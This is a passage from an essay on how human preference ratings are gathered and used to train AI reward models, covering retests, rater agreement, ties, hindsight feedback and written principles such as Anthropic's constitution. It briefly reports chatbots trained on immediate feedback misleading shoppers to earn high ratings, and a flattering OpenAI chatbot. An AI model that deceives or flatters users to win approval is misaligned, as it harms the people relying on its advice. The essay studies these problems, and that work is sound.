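One alternative is to find out which judgements are stable before training on them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They think engineers need 15 to 20 repeats to estimate a rater's consistency, which at 5% means giving her at least 300 items. Engineers could then multiply each judgement's contribution to the loss by a weight w, which is smaller for unstable judgements:

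loss = Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the ordinary loss for judgement i. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested this weighting.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of this kind. For questions they had once asked ChatGPT, people compared an answer that used personal information about them with one that didn't, and said which they would prefer to receive. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from picking at random among the five options. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for those they had called "slightly better". With so few judgements, that gap could easily be chance, but the researchers kept only the "much better" verdicts, 291 of 821, for their reward model. If the "slightly better" verdicts were sincere valuations when people gave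 them, the researchers discarded those valuations as well as noise.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that uses agreement between raters instead of retests. The method estimates how reliable each rater is, uses those estimates to infer the true verdict on each pair, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It then drops the pairs that come out as ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree on them. If all raters are equally reliable, a unanimous verdict counts about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split.

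They tested the parts of the method on a small Llama model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the trained model beat an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 43.7% |
| Without the pairs that raters felt least confident about | 45.2% |
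| Pairs weighted by agreement | 42.5% |
| Verdicts inferred from raters' reliability | 45.4% |
| Inferred verdicts, weighted by agreement | 46.6% |

Weighting alone did not help. Most of the gain came from inferring the verdicts again, which raised the share of pairs that were tied, and therefore discarded, from 12% to 29%. With a stronger base model, the full method scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO on this test (77.1% against 78.2%).

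Agreement between raters is also a poor substitute for the stability of each rater's judgments. A rater who always prefers short answers will look unreliable in a group that likes long ones, even though she would give the same ratings if asked again. Huang and colleagues' method may therefore remove noise but also lose more of the spread of opinions.

### Ways to decline a comparison

Raters who have to pick a winner can't report that they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues would add an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option and not penalise raters for using it. But one such option may not be enough. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes a study in which some people could mark options as equal and others could only tick "I don't know". When people judged several options together, those who couldn't mark a tie left significantly more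 comparisons undecided. Raters therefore need separate boxes for "these are equally good" and "I can't compare these", as well as one for "both are bad".

Engineers can train on ties once they have them. Liu and colleagues turn each verdict into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for "the same" and 0.75 for "slightly better", and minimise

loss = −Z log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − Z) log σ(r_B − r_A)

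At Z = 0.75, the loss is smallest when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, so training does not push the gap beyond that. Liu and colleagues found that replacing some of the clear verdicts with ties improved their reward models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that reward models misjudge the strength of preferences when raters cannot mark ties.

Liu and colleagues would give 0.75 a definite meaning by telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would think the answer better. This makes the number easier to use, but it asks raters to predict other people's opinions, which they can do without having a preference or making a valuation of their own.

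Engineers also have to decide what it means when a rater declines to choose. *DPO Unchained* (2025) treats declining as a sign that the rater can't compare the two answers. Economists more often add an "outside option" of taking neither, so that declining means neither is good enough. The value of the outside option marks a point between acceptable and unacceptable answers, so this approach could restore information that ordinary comparisons lose.

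As with "don't know" options in surveys, none of these will catch every non-attitude.

### Asking about goodness and choice separately

A rating form could ask both "Is this a good answer?" and "Would you choose it over the other one?" Engineers could then train a model to predict how users would respond to each question, and decide which prediction they need for a given purpose. A user might say that a reassuring reply was good, but that she would rather have had the blunt one. If the form asked for only a single rating, engineers would have to guess whether she was judging the reply's quality or stating her preference.

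Answering one question may affect the answer to the other, since people who have just called an answer good may feel they ought to choose it. Engineers could ask the questions on different days or ask different people, but they would then have trouble telling a real difference from ordinary fluctuation. Liang and colleagues collected both ratings and choices from people who used their finished chatbots, but to evaluate the chatbots, not to train them.

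### Predicting more than one number

A reward model that predicts a range of scores can distinguish an answer that everyone rates 5 from one rated 7, 7 and 1, although both average 5. Somebody still has to choose a rule for ranking such answers. Engineers who worry about danger could rank them by their lowest likely score, which favours the first, while those who want to please most people could choose a rule that favours the second.

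Using a separate model for each quality keeps some information about which kind of worth a rater had in mind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Engineers trained both on pairwise comparisons, so neither has a fixed point between good and bad.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* infers the qualities themselves from the raters' choices. An AI model reads ten comparisons at a time, along with the answer each person chose, and proposes features that might explain the choices. After several rounds, it merges the proposals into a short list. One such list had twelve features, including whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The researchers then fit a weight for each feature. The resulting model correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences among people it hadn't been trained on,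 compared with 59.6% for an AI grader that simply judged which answer the user would prefer.

This is close to the 74% of strong preferences that people repeated after three days, but a better model could probably score higher. If people gave their usual answer 85% of the time, they would repeat an answer about 74% of the time, while a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 85% of the time.

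The method suits people who can't explain their valuations, because it doesn't ask them for reasons. This avoids the risk that they talk themselves into a different opinion. Researchers can also test the AI model's explanations against new choices. But a feature can predict choices without being what people cared about, and the list will leave out any merit that neither they nor the AI model can put into words.

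Engineers can also keep the human judgements available instead of compressing them into a reward model. One method in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gives an AI grader what two to six people said about two earlier answers to a prompt, then has it compare new answers to the same prompt. The grader can use each person's judgement, but only on prompts for which people have already judged answers.

### Ratings given after the consequences

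Liang and colleagues' own remedy was to delay the feedback. The AI model judged the conversation only after the simulated customer had decided what to buy and the model had been shown whether the product met the customer's requirement. They call this *hindsight simulation* because nobody has to suffer the consequences of bad advice.

The researchers then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, questioned a chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

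| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots equally, so those ratings didn't show which one had misled them. The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a test of several kinds of hallucination, where higher scores are better, the original model averaged 0.44, the one trained on immediate feedback averaged 0.43, and the one trained on hindsight averaged 0.50.

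A defender of the preference reading can welcome this result. The participants had always wanted a suitable product, but their first ratings were too high because they believed something false. Hindsight corrected that belief without changing what they wanted. Hindsight would do little for the documentary viewer, who had already seen the whole film when she gave it five stars.

The method also needs an outcome that somebody can check. Liang and colleagues assigned each participant a requirement, so it was clear whether the advice had worked. It is harder to say what someone should learn before she rates a poem or a few words of comfort. An AI model gave all the feedback used in training, so the experiment doesn't show how well hindsight ratings by people would work.

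### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training each AI system to meet standards suited to its role, instead of treating preferences as the target. The people affected, they say, should negotiate these standards. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects the values behind a request and avoids harming others.

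One example is asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but that wouldn't settle whether a good assistant should write them.

On this proposal, a rating means something like "good, for an assistant", just as the viewer's five stars may have meant "excellent, for a documentary". The rater needn't want the answer for herself. She also doesn't have to explain her rating, because the model can learn the standard from many examples. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore come close to the valuation reading, and they allow for valuations that nobody can explain.

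Ratings without reasons are less useful when people disagree. If most raters fail to notice that a reply demeans a minority, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would consider giving more weight to the people it could harm. Somebody would have to give reasons to defend that decision to everyone else. An unexplained rating may show that something is wrong with a reply, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who sees nothing wrong.

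People may not have settled views about standards either. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that many people would endorse an abstract principle they had never seriously considered, and that support for "AI should be honest" might differ from support for "AI should not deceive users". The reply to the instrumental defence also applies to the proposal, because a model trained to meet a standard will still be disposed to choose some answers over others. The hope is that a standard is a better goal for it than whatever pleased the raters.

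### Written principles with reasons

Companies can also write the standards down. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles for Claude with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions, including replies that fit the document's values and rankings of possible replies. Those rankings come from a model's interpretation of a text rather than a human rater's verdict.

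Anthropic argues that a model will apply a principle better in new situations if it understands the reasons for it. This is plausible, since teaching a model a narrow rule can give it an unwanted trait, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't report any measurements comparing teaching reasons with teaching rules.

This kind of training requires stated principles, but it leaves some room for unexplained valuations because a principle can name a quality without defining it. Askell and Carlsmith say that words like "goodness" and "wisdom" in the document generally mean whatever they normally mean in that context. A model may learn to recognise a wise reply from the many ways people have used the word, much as Sibley's critic could recognise a delicate vase without a list of conditions. The document also asks Claude to take moral intuitions seriously "even when they resist systematic justification".

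A merit that nobody has named is harder to include. Edelman, who writes about how to define values precisely, gives the example of a cyclist who starts to notice the wind on her skin and decides that this is a better way to ride. He thinks she has the value before she turns it into a goal. She may also have it before she can write it down as a principle. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value" as a basis for aligning both AI and institutions, but any such model still needs a source for its values.

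The testers who felt that OpenAI's flattering chatbot was slightly off could not have written a principle against it, because they hadn't identified what was wrong. A company that trained only on written principles would not train on their reaction, but it could still use such reactions to revise the principles. If people keep disliking replies that satisfy every written principle, the company can compare those replies with ones people like and try to work out what the principles leave out.
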